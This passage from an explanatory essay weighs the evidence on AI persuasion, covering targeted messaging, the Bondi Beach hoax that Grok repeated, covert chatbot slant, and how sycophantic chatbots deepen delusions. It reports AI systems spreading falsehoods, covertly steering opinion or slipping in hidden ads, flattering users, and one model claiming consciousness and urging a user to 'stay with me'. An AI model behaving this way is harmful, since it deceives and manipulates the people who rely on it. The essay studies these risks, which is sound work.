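Yazan and colleagues did test persuasion, though with fewer personal details. Their 407 participants read about a fictional city, Harborview, where experts recommended setting money aside for the risks of a new flood barrier. A chatbot then argued against the experts. With some participants it explained its points through their job or hobby, with some it was warm, using praise and emojis, and with some it did both. The plain, impersonal version was the most persuasive. Tailoring or warmth alone made the chatbot less persuasive, but the two together did about as well as the plain version. The chatbot announced that it would explain things based on the person's background, and subtler tailoring might avoid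 putting people off.

The chatbot in *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) uses still more intimate data, adapting to the user's physiological signals without telling them. Its effects are worth measuring carefully, because in earlier experiments changing a chatbot's style altered people's trust and empathy but didn't consistently change how much they donated.

None of these experiments compared a persuader that had months of someone's real conversations with the same persuader without them. Until one does, the small gains from demographic targeting are weak evidence about what a chatbot company, or someone who stole its data, could achieve.

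### The same message, a different thousand people

Choosing whom to contact can make a large difference even if tailoring the message makes none. Suppose a city has 100,000 adults, 5,000 of whom are easy to persuade on some subject. A message persuades 30% of those 5,000 and 2% of everyone else, and a campaign can afford to contact only 1,000 people.

| Who gets the message | Easy to move | Others | Persuaded |
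|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people at random | 50 | 950 | 34 |
| 1,000 people chosen by a program that is right half the time | 500 | 500 | 160 |
| 1,000 people chosen by a perfect program | 1,000 | 0 | 300 |

The imperfect program persuades nearly five times as many people with the same message. Tailoring that made the message 70% more persuasive would raise the first row only from 34 to about 58. If each contact costs $3.68, as in Chen and colleagues' first advertising campaign, selection cuts the cost per persuaded person from $108 to $23, provided the chosen people cost no more to reach.

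However, selection does not make anyone easier to persuade. A campaign that could reach the whole city would persuade 3,400 people without it. Selection is most useful to someone who can hold the attention of only a limited number of people, or who wants to avoid notice, since far fewer people could report a message sent to 1,000 people than one sent to 100,000.

These differences between people also affect what an experiment can detect. Suppose a chatbot moves 1% of participants by 60 points and has no effect on the rest, so the average shift is 0.6 points. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error could easily be 2 points, and the researchers would report no detectable effect. But if 10 million people then used the chatbot, 100,000 of them would change their beliefs drastically. The delusions that some people have developed while using chatbots may be this kind of harm. To detect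 it, researchers would have to look for the people who moved furthest, which would require many more participants than measuring an average.

### How well anyone can find the people who are easy to move

Some evidence on selection comes from human campaigns. Field experiments usually find that campaign contact has no effect on people's choice of candidate. A rare exception is when a candidate takes unusually unpopular positions and the opposing campaign invests heavily in identifying persuadable voters.

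Kim and colleagues' study of the 2016 election suggests a much larger effect. About 13,500 people installed software that recorded the advertisements they saw in the six weeks before the vote, and the researchers then checked official records to see which of them had voted. Advertisements that discouraged voting went disproportionately to non-white people in majority-minority counties in closely fought states. Across the whole sample, people who saw such an advertisement were 1.86 percentage points less likely to vote than similar people who did not. Among the people the advertisers had targeted, the gap was 17.3 points.

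This result is consistent with an average that hides a large effect on a few people, but there are several reasons for doubt. The advertisers chose who saw the messages, so the two groups may have differed in ways that the researchers could not adjust for. The estimate for the small targeted group is also imprecise. Turnout did not differ significantly between people who saw these advertisements and people who saw no political advertisements. Kim and colleagues urge caution about inferring cause and effect. They also translate the average into 4.7 million lost votes, but that is about 1.86% of all American adults, so it would be right only if every adult had seen such an advertisement.

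The advertisers selected people by race and location because they wanted certain people to stay at home. Even if the 17-point figure is correct, it does not show that they could identify gullible people. Finding individuals who are easy to persuade is harder. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants filled in a questionnaire designed by psychologists to measure susceptibility to persuasion, but their scores were only weakly and inconsistently related to whether the AI persuaded them. People who enjoy thinking hard were more resistant, by about 4 percentage points for each standard deviation on that part of the questionnaire (roughly the gap between an average person and someone who scores higher than five people in six). A program that relied on such scores would be right far less than half the time in the city example.

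A chatbot can instead learn from how people respond to it. *MERIT* (2026) describes a system for selling insurance that keeps a running estimate of how persuadable each customer profile is. It also records which approaches, such as logic or emotion, have worked and what each profile conceded in earlier negotiations. A company could use these records to choose whom to approach and what to say. But success with profiles would not show that the system can judge real customers, who may be much less predictable.

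Fraudsters already have a simpler method than targeting. They send an implausible message to many people and talk only to those who answer. They need no data about the recipients, who select themselves by replying. AI could make this filtering less important by lowering labour costs. A person with time for twenty victims has to pick the most promising ones, but an AI system can keep talking to everyone who replies, including people who need months of persuasion.

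### Influence on a few powerful people

Influential people are much easier to pick out, because they are well known. Suppose a message has a 1% chance of persuading each reader. Sending it to 1,000 voters would gain about ten votes, while sending it to ten ministers would have a roughly 10% chance of persuading at least one, who may control an army or a health service. Ministers are probably harder to persuade than voters, but the harm from persuading one could be so much greater that even a small chance matters.

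Lobbyists and royal favourites have long gained influence by persuading a few powerful people. To get Hitler appointed chancellor, his conservative backers had to persuade only President Hindenburg. Persuading a few officials has never required much labour, so AI's low cost adds little. Tailoring might add more, since officials leave a long public record of speeches and interviews. However, the experiments on ordinary people give only weak reason to expect a large gain.

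The more important change is probably access. A stranger's message has to get past a minister's staff, but a chatbot that the minister uses to summarise papers and draft decisions already has access. If many officials use the same model, one hidden bias could influence all of them. A human adviser would have to work in every office at once to do the same.

There is very little evidence about how officials would respond. Most experiments recruit members of the public, whose decisions have no consequences outside the study. The Harborview experiment comes closer to an official's situation than most, because participants were given expert advice and had to decide on a public budget. In every version, most of those who had approved the budget rejected it after talking to the chatbot. But they knew nothing about the subject beforehand, their choice had no real consequences, and the experts could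 not reply. Knowing more might not have helped them much, since *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* found that expertise in physics, logic or probability did not make people more resistant to the AI's arguments.

Colleagues can also overrule a real official, but this is harder when the official can act alone or must decide in secret, or when the colleagues have all consulted the same chatbot.

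## What speed adds

Arguments about the speed of AI persuasion often conflate three kinds of speed. *Reply speed* is how fast a system answers within a conversation. *Release speed* is how soon after an event someone can produce and circulate a false account of it. *Testing speed* is how quickly a persuader can try out and improve messages.

The results of the conversation experiments already include the effect of reply speed. AI's lead over coached debaters vanished when Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to a human pace, so an estimate of added risk based on the full-speed lead already counts reply speed. The other two kinds of speed need separate estimates.

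### How much a few hours matter

If 100 people have seen a false claim by noon and the number doubles every half hour, 6,400 will have seen it by three o'clock and 409,600 by six. If a correction stops the claim completely, sending it out at three instead of six would keep about 403,000 people from seeing the claim.

At that rate, the claim would reach 1.7 billion people by midnight, about a fifth of the world's population. In practice, growth slows as a claim spreads, because more of each sharer's contacts have already seen it. If only *K* people could ever see the claim, a standard formula for its reach is *K* / (1 + (*K*/100 − 1) × 2⁻²ᵗ).

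| Possible audience | Reached after 3 hours | Reached after 6 hours | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 6,400 | 409,600 | 64 |
| 100,000 | 6,000 | 80,400 | 13 |
| 10,000 | 3,900 | 9,800 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 880 | 1,000 | 1.1 |

In a village of 1,000, both corrections come too late to protect many people. If one arrived after an hour, only about 300 people would have seen the claim. A few hours therefore matter most when the possible audience is very large, while in a small community only the first hour or two matters much.

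While growth is unrestricted, a false account's reach quadruples every hour, so releasing it an hour earlier makes its reach four times as large at any later time, and correcting it an hour earlier cuts its final reach to a quarter. AI adds risk here only if it speeds up falsehoods more than it speeds up corrections.

In practice, corrections slow a claim down but don't stop it. On X, volunteers write Community Notes on misleading posts, and a note appears publicly once raters who usually disagree with one another find it helpful. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which reposts fell by 46% after a post received a note. If growth slowed by the same proportion, a claim with no audience limit that received its note after three hours would still reach about 60,000 people by the sixth hour.

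The model also leaves out how soon people act. The crowd in Southport gathered more than a day after the false name appeared, so it may have made little difference if the name had appeared an hour earlier or later. Traders can react within minutes. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) lists a synthetic image of an explosion near the Pentagon that coincided with a brief dip in share prices in May 2023.

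### The first hours after an attack

On 14 December 2025, two gunmen attacked a Jewish festival at Bondi Beach in Sydney and killed at least 15 people. At about 6:45 p.m. a bystander named Ahmed al Ahmed, a fruit-shop owner originally from Syria, wrestled a gun from one of them. Footage of this was on X about an hour later. But a website posing as an Australian news outlet credited an IT professional called Edward Crabtree with disarming the gunman. DW's *Fact check* (2025) found from domain records that someone had registered the site in Iceland hours after the attack. Information Age's *Grok lies about Bondi Beach shooting* describes the site as seemingly AI-generated.

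Grok, the chatbot built into X, then gave users Crabtree's name and said he had pinned the attacker down despite being shot twice. It repeated the claim to several people over the next hour or so, then its answers began to waver, and it later called the story fake news from a newly created website, according to Startup Daily. By about 11 p.m., the television network 7News had identified Ahmed and experts had exposed the website, according to Indicator's *How the Crabtree conspiracy played out on X's Community Notes*. Grok was still occasionally naming Crabtree at 4 a.m. It also described the real footage as an old video of a man climbing a palm tree.

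Ordinary rumour would probably have caused much of this. Many people on X did not want the hero to be a Muslim immigrant, and some claimed, without help from the website, that he was Christian or had been born in Australia. A person could also have written the Crabtree article in half an hour. AI may have produced it sooner, and Grok served as a second source that seemed independent.

People did not need AI to put an innocent man in danger after the Bondi Beach terrorist attack. Users found an old photograph of a man with the same name as one of the gunmen and posted it as a picture of the attacker. The man faced serious threats after his driving licence details leaked online, according to Vision of Humanity's *Understanding misinformation after a terrorist attack in the wake of Bondi Beach*.

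On 10 and 11 October 2026, attacks on Riyadh's main airport, claimed by Yemen's Houthi rebels, killed at least 14 people. Entrevue's *Riyadh Attacks* reports that an AI-generated clip of travellers running from an explosion drew 1.7 million views on X and spread in six languages. But the clip had circulated since March, so the speed of AI generation had nothing to do with its success that weekend. People reused it, just as they reused genuine footage of Dubai's airport from February. Full Fact's *Old and fake videos shared as Riyadh airport attacks* describes one compilation that joined the AI clip to the Dubai footage, and another that also included a few seconds of real video from Riyadh.

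Real pictures in a false context remain the most common form of visual misinformation, although AI-generated material has risen rapidly, according to research that *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) reviews. Old footage is free and immediately available, so AI saves little time. AI's advantage is that it can match the new event more closely. Someone using old footage has to find a past event that looks similar, whereas AI can generate an image of a burning airport that resembles the right one. Another fake that Entrevue examined, with 2.9 million views, was an altered stock photograph from 2016.

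### Whether AI corrects as fast as it misleads

AI can also speed up correction. Users on X can ask Grok under any post whether the post is true. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) studied 169,137 of these exchanges from spring 2025. Grok typically answered within 2.7 minutes, while the first visible Community Note typically appeared 21 hours after the post.

However, a faster chatbot would not make people ask sooner or show its answers to more people. People who wanted to check a claim typically asked about six hours after the post went up. In the model with no audience limit, more than 400,000 people would have seen the claim by then. X displayed the median Grok reply only 44 times, so the answer probably reached few people besides the person who had asked.

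Community Notes reach more readers because they appear on the misleading post itself. Since September 2025, X has let AI programs propose notes, but human raters still decide which ones everyone sees. Miller and colleagues, who work on the feature for X's owner, report that the daily number of approved notes has since risen by 86%. In June 2026, the company's own program wrote 52% of them. When that program and another writer proposed notes on the same post, the program's note came first 60% of the time.

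Much of the delay still comes from waiting for people. X offers a post to AI writers only after users have shown some doubt about it, and even in the largest and fastest feed, the median post was already three hours old by then. A note then needs about ten human ratings before it can appear.

In an independent test at MIT, Li and Bakker (*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, 2026) ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with human notes on the same posts. Raters on the left, right and centre all found the AI notes more helpful on average, although helpfulness ratings don't measure accuracy. On posts that received both kinds, two-thirds of the human notes came first. The AI writer had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, so it may add least against fakes like the Riyadh clips.

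*Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) examined 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok to verify in January and February 2026, and only 3.3% had a visible Community Note. Where Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51% of the posts to be true. X does not display Community Notes that confirm a post, so a chatbot can give users confirmation that the notes cannot. Such confirmation could help in a crisis, when people also doubt real footage, if the chatbot is right.

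In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand compared verdicts on 100 posts and found that Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64% of the time. In newer figures from the same team, which Wack and Warren quote, the two rates are closer, at 57.9% and 59.3%. Grok thus agreed with the fact-checkers almost as often as they agreed with one another, but they disagreed so often that this is a weak guarantee of accuracy. The team also found that chatbot fact-checks made the beliefs of 1,592 Americans more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. However, an older experiment by DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, found that AI fact-checks can leave people worse at telling true headlines from false ones.

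Averages across all kinds of posts may also hide poor performance on breaking news. The Star's *Hey chatbot, is this true?* (2025) reported that people who asked chatbots to verify claims during a four-day conflict between India and Pakistan in 2025 were given more falsehoods. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) described similar trouble that June, and the Bondi errors came six months later. CJR, a journalism magazine, describes an AI note writer that wrongly disputed footage of a 2025 protest and later corrected itself.

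A chatbot that searches the web depends on what people have published, and in the first hours after an event that may include a hoax site and very little reporting. AI shortens the writing of both false and accurate accounts, but it does much less to shorten the reporting that only accurate ones need, such as interviewing witnesses to establish a hero's real name. In the 2026 Middle East conflict, some of Grok's accurate answers cited professional fact-checkers, according to ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026). If platforms cut back on human checkers because chatbots seem to replace them, the chatbots will have fewer fact-checks to draw on.

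### Testing messages quickly

A persuader with an AI model could have it write 100 versions of a message, show each to a different random group and measure how far opinions move. The model would then write 100 variations on the most persuasive version, and the process would repeat.

Campaigns have long run single rounds of testing on advertisements that people wrote. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 such experiments from 2018 and 2020, with 617 advertisements and over 500,000 respondents. In 2020 races below the presidential level, the average advertisement moved vote choice by 1.2 points, with a standard deviation of 0.5, so roughly one in six would beat that average by more than half a point. General theories of persuasion, such as the idea that negative advertisements work best, poorly predicted which advertisements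 would do well, so campaigns can't reliably pick the best ones without testing.

The table below uses those 2020 figures to estimate how much a campaign gains by testing more versions, assuming that effects follow a bell curve. The last column is for tests with a margin of error of about 2 points either way, which takes about 5,000 viewers per version in a simple experiment.

| Versions tested | Effect of the winner, perfect tests (points) | Effect of the winner, realistic tests (points) |
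|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 | 1.9 |

The gains from testing more versions in one round level off quickly. AI makes it easy to write a thousand versions, but testing them all would take five million viewers and add about 0.1 points to what a hundred versions achieve. When tests are imprecise, the version that scores best often does so by chance.

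The effects also shrink outside surveys. *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* confirms the team's estimate that an advertisement's effect in a survey is about 100 times its effect in the field. If so, even a campaign that tested 100 advertisements and identified the best one without error would gain only about 130 more votes per million viewers than it would with an average advertisement. Hewitt and colleagues point out that this favours rich campaigns, which can afford to show their best advertisement to millions of people.

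Repeating the loop might do better, since each round starts from the last winner and could find an approach that nobody tried in the first. Research on voter turnout offers some support. According to Good Authority, campaigns made dramatic gains in turnout by rigorously testing new tactics. But features that worked in 2018 often failed in 2020, so improvements may not accumulate from one election to the next. A campaign that could retest every night would adapt to such changes better than one that tests once a month.

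The fastest version of the loop would replace most of the viewers with a model that predicts their reactions. In the 19-model study, using such a model to choose the most promising of at least 12 drafts added 2.3 points in live conversations. Nobody repeated this kind of selection over many generations of messages, so it is still unknown whether the gains would continue or level off after a few rounds.

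### Whether people and institutions keep up

An institution can sometimes adapt to AI tools in months rather than years. In X's correction system, AI programs went from writing none of the approved notes to writing about half of them within a year. But a company can change its own software much faster than a government can change how people behave.

A European rule requiring machine-readable marks on AI-generated content took effect in August 2026. Two months later, Entrevue found that enforcement was still uneven. One of the Riyadh videos carried Google's invisible watermark, and a Facebook account that posted it had labelled it as AI content, but the post still got over 157,000 views. Two months is too short to judge the rule, but a mark can't protect viewers who don't notice it or don't care.

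People seem to learn quickly to be wary of an AI persuader. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), the AI's effect weakened as participants met it repeatedly. People who had resisted a deceptive AI were much less likely to go along with it afterwards, but no such change appeared with human persuaders. Learning to judge the claims themselves may be harder. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) found that AI conversations corrected particular beliefs without giving people a lasting ability to spot new falsehoods.

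Persuaders can be slow to adapt too. Political scientists began running field experiments on turnout in the late 1990s, yet in a survey cited in Grow Progress' *How Well Do Political Practitioners Actually Persuade the Public?*, only 53% of political practitioners said they often used rigorous testing. The best-funded campaigns are further ahead. Swayable's *Six insights for building winning campaigns in 2026* reports that the firm ran tests for the overwhelming majority of congressional campaigns in battleground districts in 2025. Both companies sell message testing, so their figures call for some caution. If most campaigns also take years to adopt AI testing, voters and regulators have longer to prepare than the pace of new models suggests. The delay protects less against hoaxes, because one person with a new website can start a false story before most campaigns have changed their methods.

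## Influence through chatbots people already use

A campaign that texts strangers gets one or two conversations for every hundred messages, but a popular chatbot already has an audience. People open it themselves, often every day, for help with work, a rash or a quarrel at home. OpenAI reported about 800 million weekly users of ChatGPT in 2025. Many of them have found its past answers useful, which gives them some reason to trust the next one.

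Most of these users also share a handful of models, and they rarely see the instructions a chatbot's owner gives it. The owner can change the answers everyone gets by editing one sentence of those instructions or by retraining the model. In May 2025, Grok started bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about unrelated subjects such as baseball. Its developer, xAI, said someone had altered Grok's instructions without permission. Users noticed quickly because the change was so clumsy, but a slant that appeared only when it was relevant would be much harder to spot.

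The owner of a newspaper or television chain has a similar power, but has to exercise it through editors and reporters, who may refuse, resign or tell someone. In 2018 the American company Sinclair had presenters at dozens of its local television stations read the same warning about false news. A sports website edited the clips into one video, and the script became notorious. A chatbot's owner needs only a few engineers, and because the wording of each answer varies, there is no script to expose. Outsiders can look for a slant by asking the same question many times, but they first have to guess which subjects to ask about.

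A state broadcaster decides what its audience will hear about, and in a dictatorship it may have no competitors. A chatbot mostly waits for the user to raise a subject, and a dissatisfied user can switch to another company's. Radio listeners know that their neighbours heard the same announcement, which helped RTLM gather crowds, while a chatbot's users don't know what it has told anyone else. A slanted chatbot is therefore poorly suited to starting a riot. It might be better suited to changing private opinions, since it can answer each person's doubts.

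Slanted human media change votes, though not by much. The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan compared American towns where cable television carried the conservative channel Fox News in 2000 with similar towns where it did not. They estimated that the channel gained the Republicans between 0.4 and 0.7 percentage points of the vote.

### An eight-week trial of a slanted chatbot

The best evidence on covert slant is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026). In this preregistered experiment, 3,160 people used a chatbot in one of three randomly assigned groups. In the first group, the chatbot secretly argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy, but only when the subject came up naturally. The second group used an unmodified chatbot. The third group used an unmodified chatbot and also had a single conversation in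 which an AI openly tried to change their minds.

| | Shift in attitudes (standard deviations) | Shift on a yes-or-no policy question (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 | 1 |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 |

If the standard deviation on a 0 to 100 scale were 30 points, the covert chatbot would have moved people by about one point and the open conversation by about 11.

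This is good evidence that a company can't quietly swing its users by ten or twenty points on a policy within two months just by having its chatbot argue whenever they mention the policy. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. Users do pay attention to the chatbot, but they are focused on something other than its argument.

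The gap between the open and covert effects may be smaller than it looks. If Kalla measured the effect of the open conversation soon afterwards, much of it would later have faded. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, about two-fifths of a conversation's effect remained after a month. At that rate, 0.36 would fall to about 0.14, which is still four times the covert effect. The covert estimate is also imprecise. With three groups of equal size, a simple comparison between two would have a margin of error of about 0.085 standard deviations, so the true effect could be zero or as much as 0.12. Adjusting for people's earlier answers would narrow that range.

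The average may also reflect a larger effect on a few users. Perhaps one in ten discussed the policy and shifted by 0.34, nearly as much as people in the open conversation, while the rest never mentioned it. If so, the same slant would have a much larger average effect on views about a subject everybody was asking about, such as a war or an election in its last week.

Even one percentage point could matter if it is real, since it would amount to a million people among 100 million users. It is slightly more than the estimated effect of Fox News, although the Fox figure measures votes across whole towns, including people who never watched. Eight weeks is short compared with the years people may use a chatbot, and Kalla tested a single policy on which people already had a view. A chatbot's owner could slant its answers on hundreds of subjects, including ones that users know nothing about.

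Human influencers seem able to change opinions without appearing political. In *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), researchers asked Americans to follow particular social media creators during the 2024 election campaign. People who followed mostly apolitical creators moved to the left on policy, although they did not perceive the content as political. A creator chooses the subject of each video and can mention politics at any point, while Kalla's chatbot had to wait until the conversation gave it a chance to do so. A chatbot that raised political subjects unprompted might change opinions as much as the creators did, or it might annoy people who wanted help with something else.

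A chatbot's slant has more opportunity to influence people when they use it for a task about the disputed issue. UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known* describes a *Science Advances* study in which 2,500 people wrote about subjects such as the death penalty with help from an AI system that the researchers had set to favour one side. The writers' views moved towards the AI's position, whether it leaned left or right, and moved further than when similar suggestions appeared as fixed text. Warning people about the bias, before or afterwards, made no difference. In the experiments where people discussed politics with a chatbot, warnings and disclosures roughly halved its effect, perhaps because people are more guarded in an argument than when they accept help with writing.

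Chatbot owners also have a commercial reason to influence users, who often ask a chatbot what to buy. AIhub's *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads into its responses* (2026) describes an experiment in which 179 people each used one of three chatbots for everyday online tasks. One of the chatbots included undisclosed advertisements in its answers. The researchers concluded that people probably wouldn't notice such advertisements.

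In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency had access to superhuman persuasion, its effects should be visible by now, and he sees none. One reason may be Kalla's finding that people seldom give a chatbot the chance to argue with them. The lack of visible effects is weaker evidence about what chatbot owners could do, because it might only mean that none has seriously tried.

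### When AI edits what people say to one another

AI can influence people who never talk to a chatbot by rewriting what their friends post. LinkedIn had a tool for improving users' posts, which it dropped after more than two years. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) studied how such a tool might affect public opinion. In their example, someone writes that AI might be useful for personalising education, and the improved version calls on everyone to embrace it.

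Researchers asked nine language models to improve posts that people had written on 13 contested topics, or to turn people's arguments into posts, while preserving the writer's voice and meaning. The models still shifted the opinions expressed, for example towards gun control and against atheism, and models from different companies mostly shifted them in similar directions. A model's bias when editing was only moderately related to the opinions it gave when asked directly. On atheism the two went in opposite directions, so asking a model for its opinions may not reveal its editing bias.

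Tsirtsis and colleagues then used a mathematical model to work out what would happen if people kept reading one another's edited posts. In each round, a person's opinion becomes a mixture of the one they started with and what their contacts appear to think:

**new opinion = s × original opinion + (1 − s) × average opinion in contacts' posts**

Here *s* is the person's stubbornness, between 0 and 1. The AI pulls each post part of the way towards a position of its own before the contacts read it. Since this happens in every round, the AI has the same effect as an extra friend who talks to everybody and never changes his mind.

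Suppose opinions average 50 on a 0 to 100 scale, and the AI edits every post to move it a tenth of the way towards 70. The first round of editing shifts the average post by 2 points. Tsirtsis and colleagues derive a formula for the eventual shift in people's opinions in a network where everyone is equally stubborn and influence is evenly balanced.

| Stubbornness (*s*) | Shift in posts after one edit (points) | Eventual shift in average opinion (points) |
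|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 0.3 | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| 0.1 | 2.0 | 9.5 |

When an AI model edits people's posts, the eventual shift in opinion is smaller than the bias from the first round of editing if people mostly stick to their original views, and several times larger if they mostly follow their friends. Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran simulations on a real network of about 80,000 Twitter users with 1.7 million connections, in which 60% of users let an AI model edit their posts about abortion. The average opinion shifted by up to 8.9 times the bias that one round of editing would introduce. The shift was largest when the two sides were nearly equal in size and the AI favoured the smaller one.

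This study used simulated users, so it did not measure whether real people change their minds. Researchers have checked the basic model against human behaviour in other settings, but the result depends heavily on how stubborn people are, which surely varies between topics such as abortion and school uniforms. In the simulation, the tool edited every post by the users who adopted it, and their friends never noticed that these users had begun to sound alike.

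However, Kalla's experiment is not strong evidence against this sort of build-up. It compared individuals, so any influence participants had on their friends would not have appeared in the results. Such influence can be large. In Rwanda, most of the radio's estimated effect on militia violence came from reception in neighbouring villages.

The same study includes an audit of Grok that shows how much an owner's instructions can matter. X has an "Explain this post" button that users can click to get background on a post from Grok, and the company publishes the instructions behind it. Tsirtsis and colleagues used those instructions to have Grok explain 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts about abortion, five times each. Every explanation contained three claims, for a total of 1,170. For pro-choice posts, 35% of the claims supported the post and 10% opposed it, while for pro-life posts, most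 of the claims supported the post and only 4% opposed it.

X's instructions contain four guidelines on what makes a good explanation, and the researchers removed them one at a time. The imbalance depended on the guideline to provide "truthful and based insights" and challenge mainstream narratives. ("Based" is internet slang for boldly not caring whether others approve.) Without that guideline, the difference between the two kinds of post was no longer statistically significant.

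The audit covers only one subject and 78 posts, another AI model classified the claims, and nobody tested whether the explanations changed readers' minds. The guideline does not mention abortion, so whoever wrote it may not have foreseen this effect. An owner can therefore unintentionally slant the answers that millions of people read, and one who intended to could use equally innocent wording. The researchers could trace the cause because X had published its instructions. If the instructions had been secret, they could have detected the imbalance but probably not explained it. They argue that European Union law would permit such a slant, because the AI Act's "high-risk" rules on election influence cover only systems intended for that purpose.

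### What ordinary chatbots do to political views

A chatbot can change people's views without being told to persuade them, and the change may be for the better. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses deliberative polls as a standard for judging whether it is. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens answers questions about policy, reads balanced briefing material, discusses the issues in small groups, questions competing experts, and then answers again. The change in their answers gives some idea of what the public would think if it had time to consider the issues.

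The researchers took 65 proposals from four such polls held in the United States between 2019 and 2023. They recruited 4,088 Americans and assigned most of them to discuss some of the proposals with one of six leading models. The others chatted with a model about travel. The models' only instruction in the policy discussions, printed in the supplement to *DeliberationBench*, was to keep their name and maker secret.

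The views of people who discussed policy with a chatbot tended to move in the same direction as views had after public deliberation. People who discussed travel showed no such pattern. About 44% of the policy group said the conversation had changed their views. The overall shifts were modest compared with those in experiments that instruct a chatbot to persuade.

This is moderately reassuring about how chatbots behave when their owners aren't trying to steer anyone. But moving in the same direction as a deliberative poll doesn't guarantee that the new view is right, since someone has to choose the poll's experts and write its briefing material. Half of the 12 topics were about how chatbots should behave, and AI companies have an interest in the answer. Deliberation had also narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a 0 to 10 scale, while conversations with AI left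 it about the same. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, but did not test this.

The six models came from six companies but had very similar effects, so at present a user who switches from one to another probably won't end up with very different politics. Competition between companies would also do little to cancel a slant that all their models share. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) warns that small nudges, such as a selective choice of facts, could add up to a manufactured consensus when so many people get their information the same way.

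### How a chatbot can strengthen a delusion

The experiments on slant test for small changes in belief across a large group. Some individuals' beliefs have changed much more after weeks of conversation with a chatbot that agreed with them, although nobody at the company chose what they would come to believe.

Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with its user *sycophancy*. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) traces it to training on users' ratings, since people often give good ratings to answers they agree with. People also spend more time with agreeable chatbots, so a company has a commercial reason not to correct the tendency.

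Suppose a man thinks there is a 10% chance that his colleagues are spying on him. He describes an odd incident to a chatbot, which finds it suspicious. He treats the reply as fairly independent evidence, twice as likely if the spying is real as if it isn't. Five such replies would raise his estimate to 78%, and ten would raise it to 99%. But if the chatbot would have agreed with him regardless, its replies gave him no information, and his estimate should still be 10%. This man trusts the replies too much. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling* simulates an ideal reasoner, who updates every belief exactly as probability theory requires, and concludes that even such a user can spiral into a false belief.

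*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) modelled how false beliefs pass back and forth in conversations between people and chatbots. Each side amplified the other, but the strongest influence was from the chatbot's earlier replies to its later ones, so agreement with the user may not be the most important part of the process. Once a chatbot has wrongly said that a user's colleagues are behaving suspiciously, for example, it tends to stay consistent with that, and the user hears the same error again in a more elaborate form.

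Starting a new conversation would normally clear those earlier replies. But many chatbots now have a memory feature that carries details from one conversation into the next, which could include the delusion. Memory could also help if it included the fact that a user had recently stopped sleeping, so its effect depends on how the model uses the information.

Isolation makes it less likely that anyone will challenge a delusion. A friend who hears someone say that their colleagues are spying on them might laugh, worry or offer to call a doctor. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) gives some evidence that chatbots replace part of this contact. Researchers used a browser extension to block 36 AI services for 625 ChatGPT users, some for 14 days and others for one day. Those who took the longer break became less lonely and saw more of other people. However,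 the participants were ordinary users rather than people with delusions, and the increase in social contact may be temporary.

A chatbot's owner can make its influence better or worse for all users at once. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users so much that the company withdrew it within days. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) audited how OpenAI's models handled delusional conversations. One rater described GPT-4o claiming to be conscious and telling the user to "stay with me". Raters' comments on the later GPT-5 were more mixed, saying that it calmed the user in some conversations but in others kept entertaining the user's delusional idea when it could have ended the discussion.

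A chatbot can help users by disagreeing with them. *Just the Facts* (2026) found that conversations with an AI that supplied relevant facts and counter-arguments lowered belief in conspiracy theories by about 12 points, even though the AI had not been told to persuade. The effect was much weaker when researchers told the AI to persuade people without evidence or reasoned argument. Chatbots could therefore reduce false beliefs overall while making them much worse in a small number of people. It isn't clear that facts would help people with delusions, which usually resist evidence far more than ordinary conspiracy beliefs do.

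### How often it happens

According to *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or roughly 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. (Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, often with delusions or hallucinations.) OpenAI also estimated that 0.15%, or 1.2 million, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.

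These numbers do not measure how much harm ChatGPT adds. Schizophrenia alone affects about 0.3% of people worldwide. If ChatGPT's users were typical, about 2.4 million of them would have it, more than four times the 560,000 who showed signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Many of those 560,000 would presumably have been ill without a chatbot. People can also hide their symptoms, and software that scans conversations will miss some cases and wrongly flag others.

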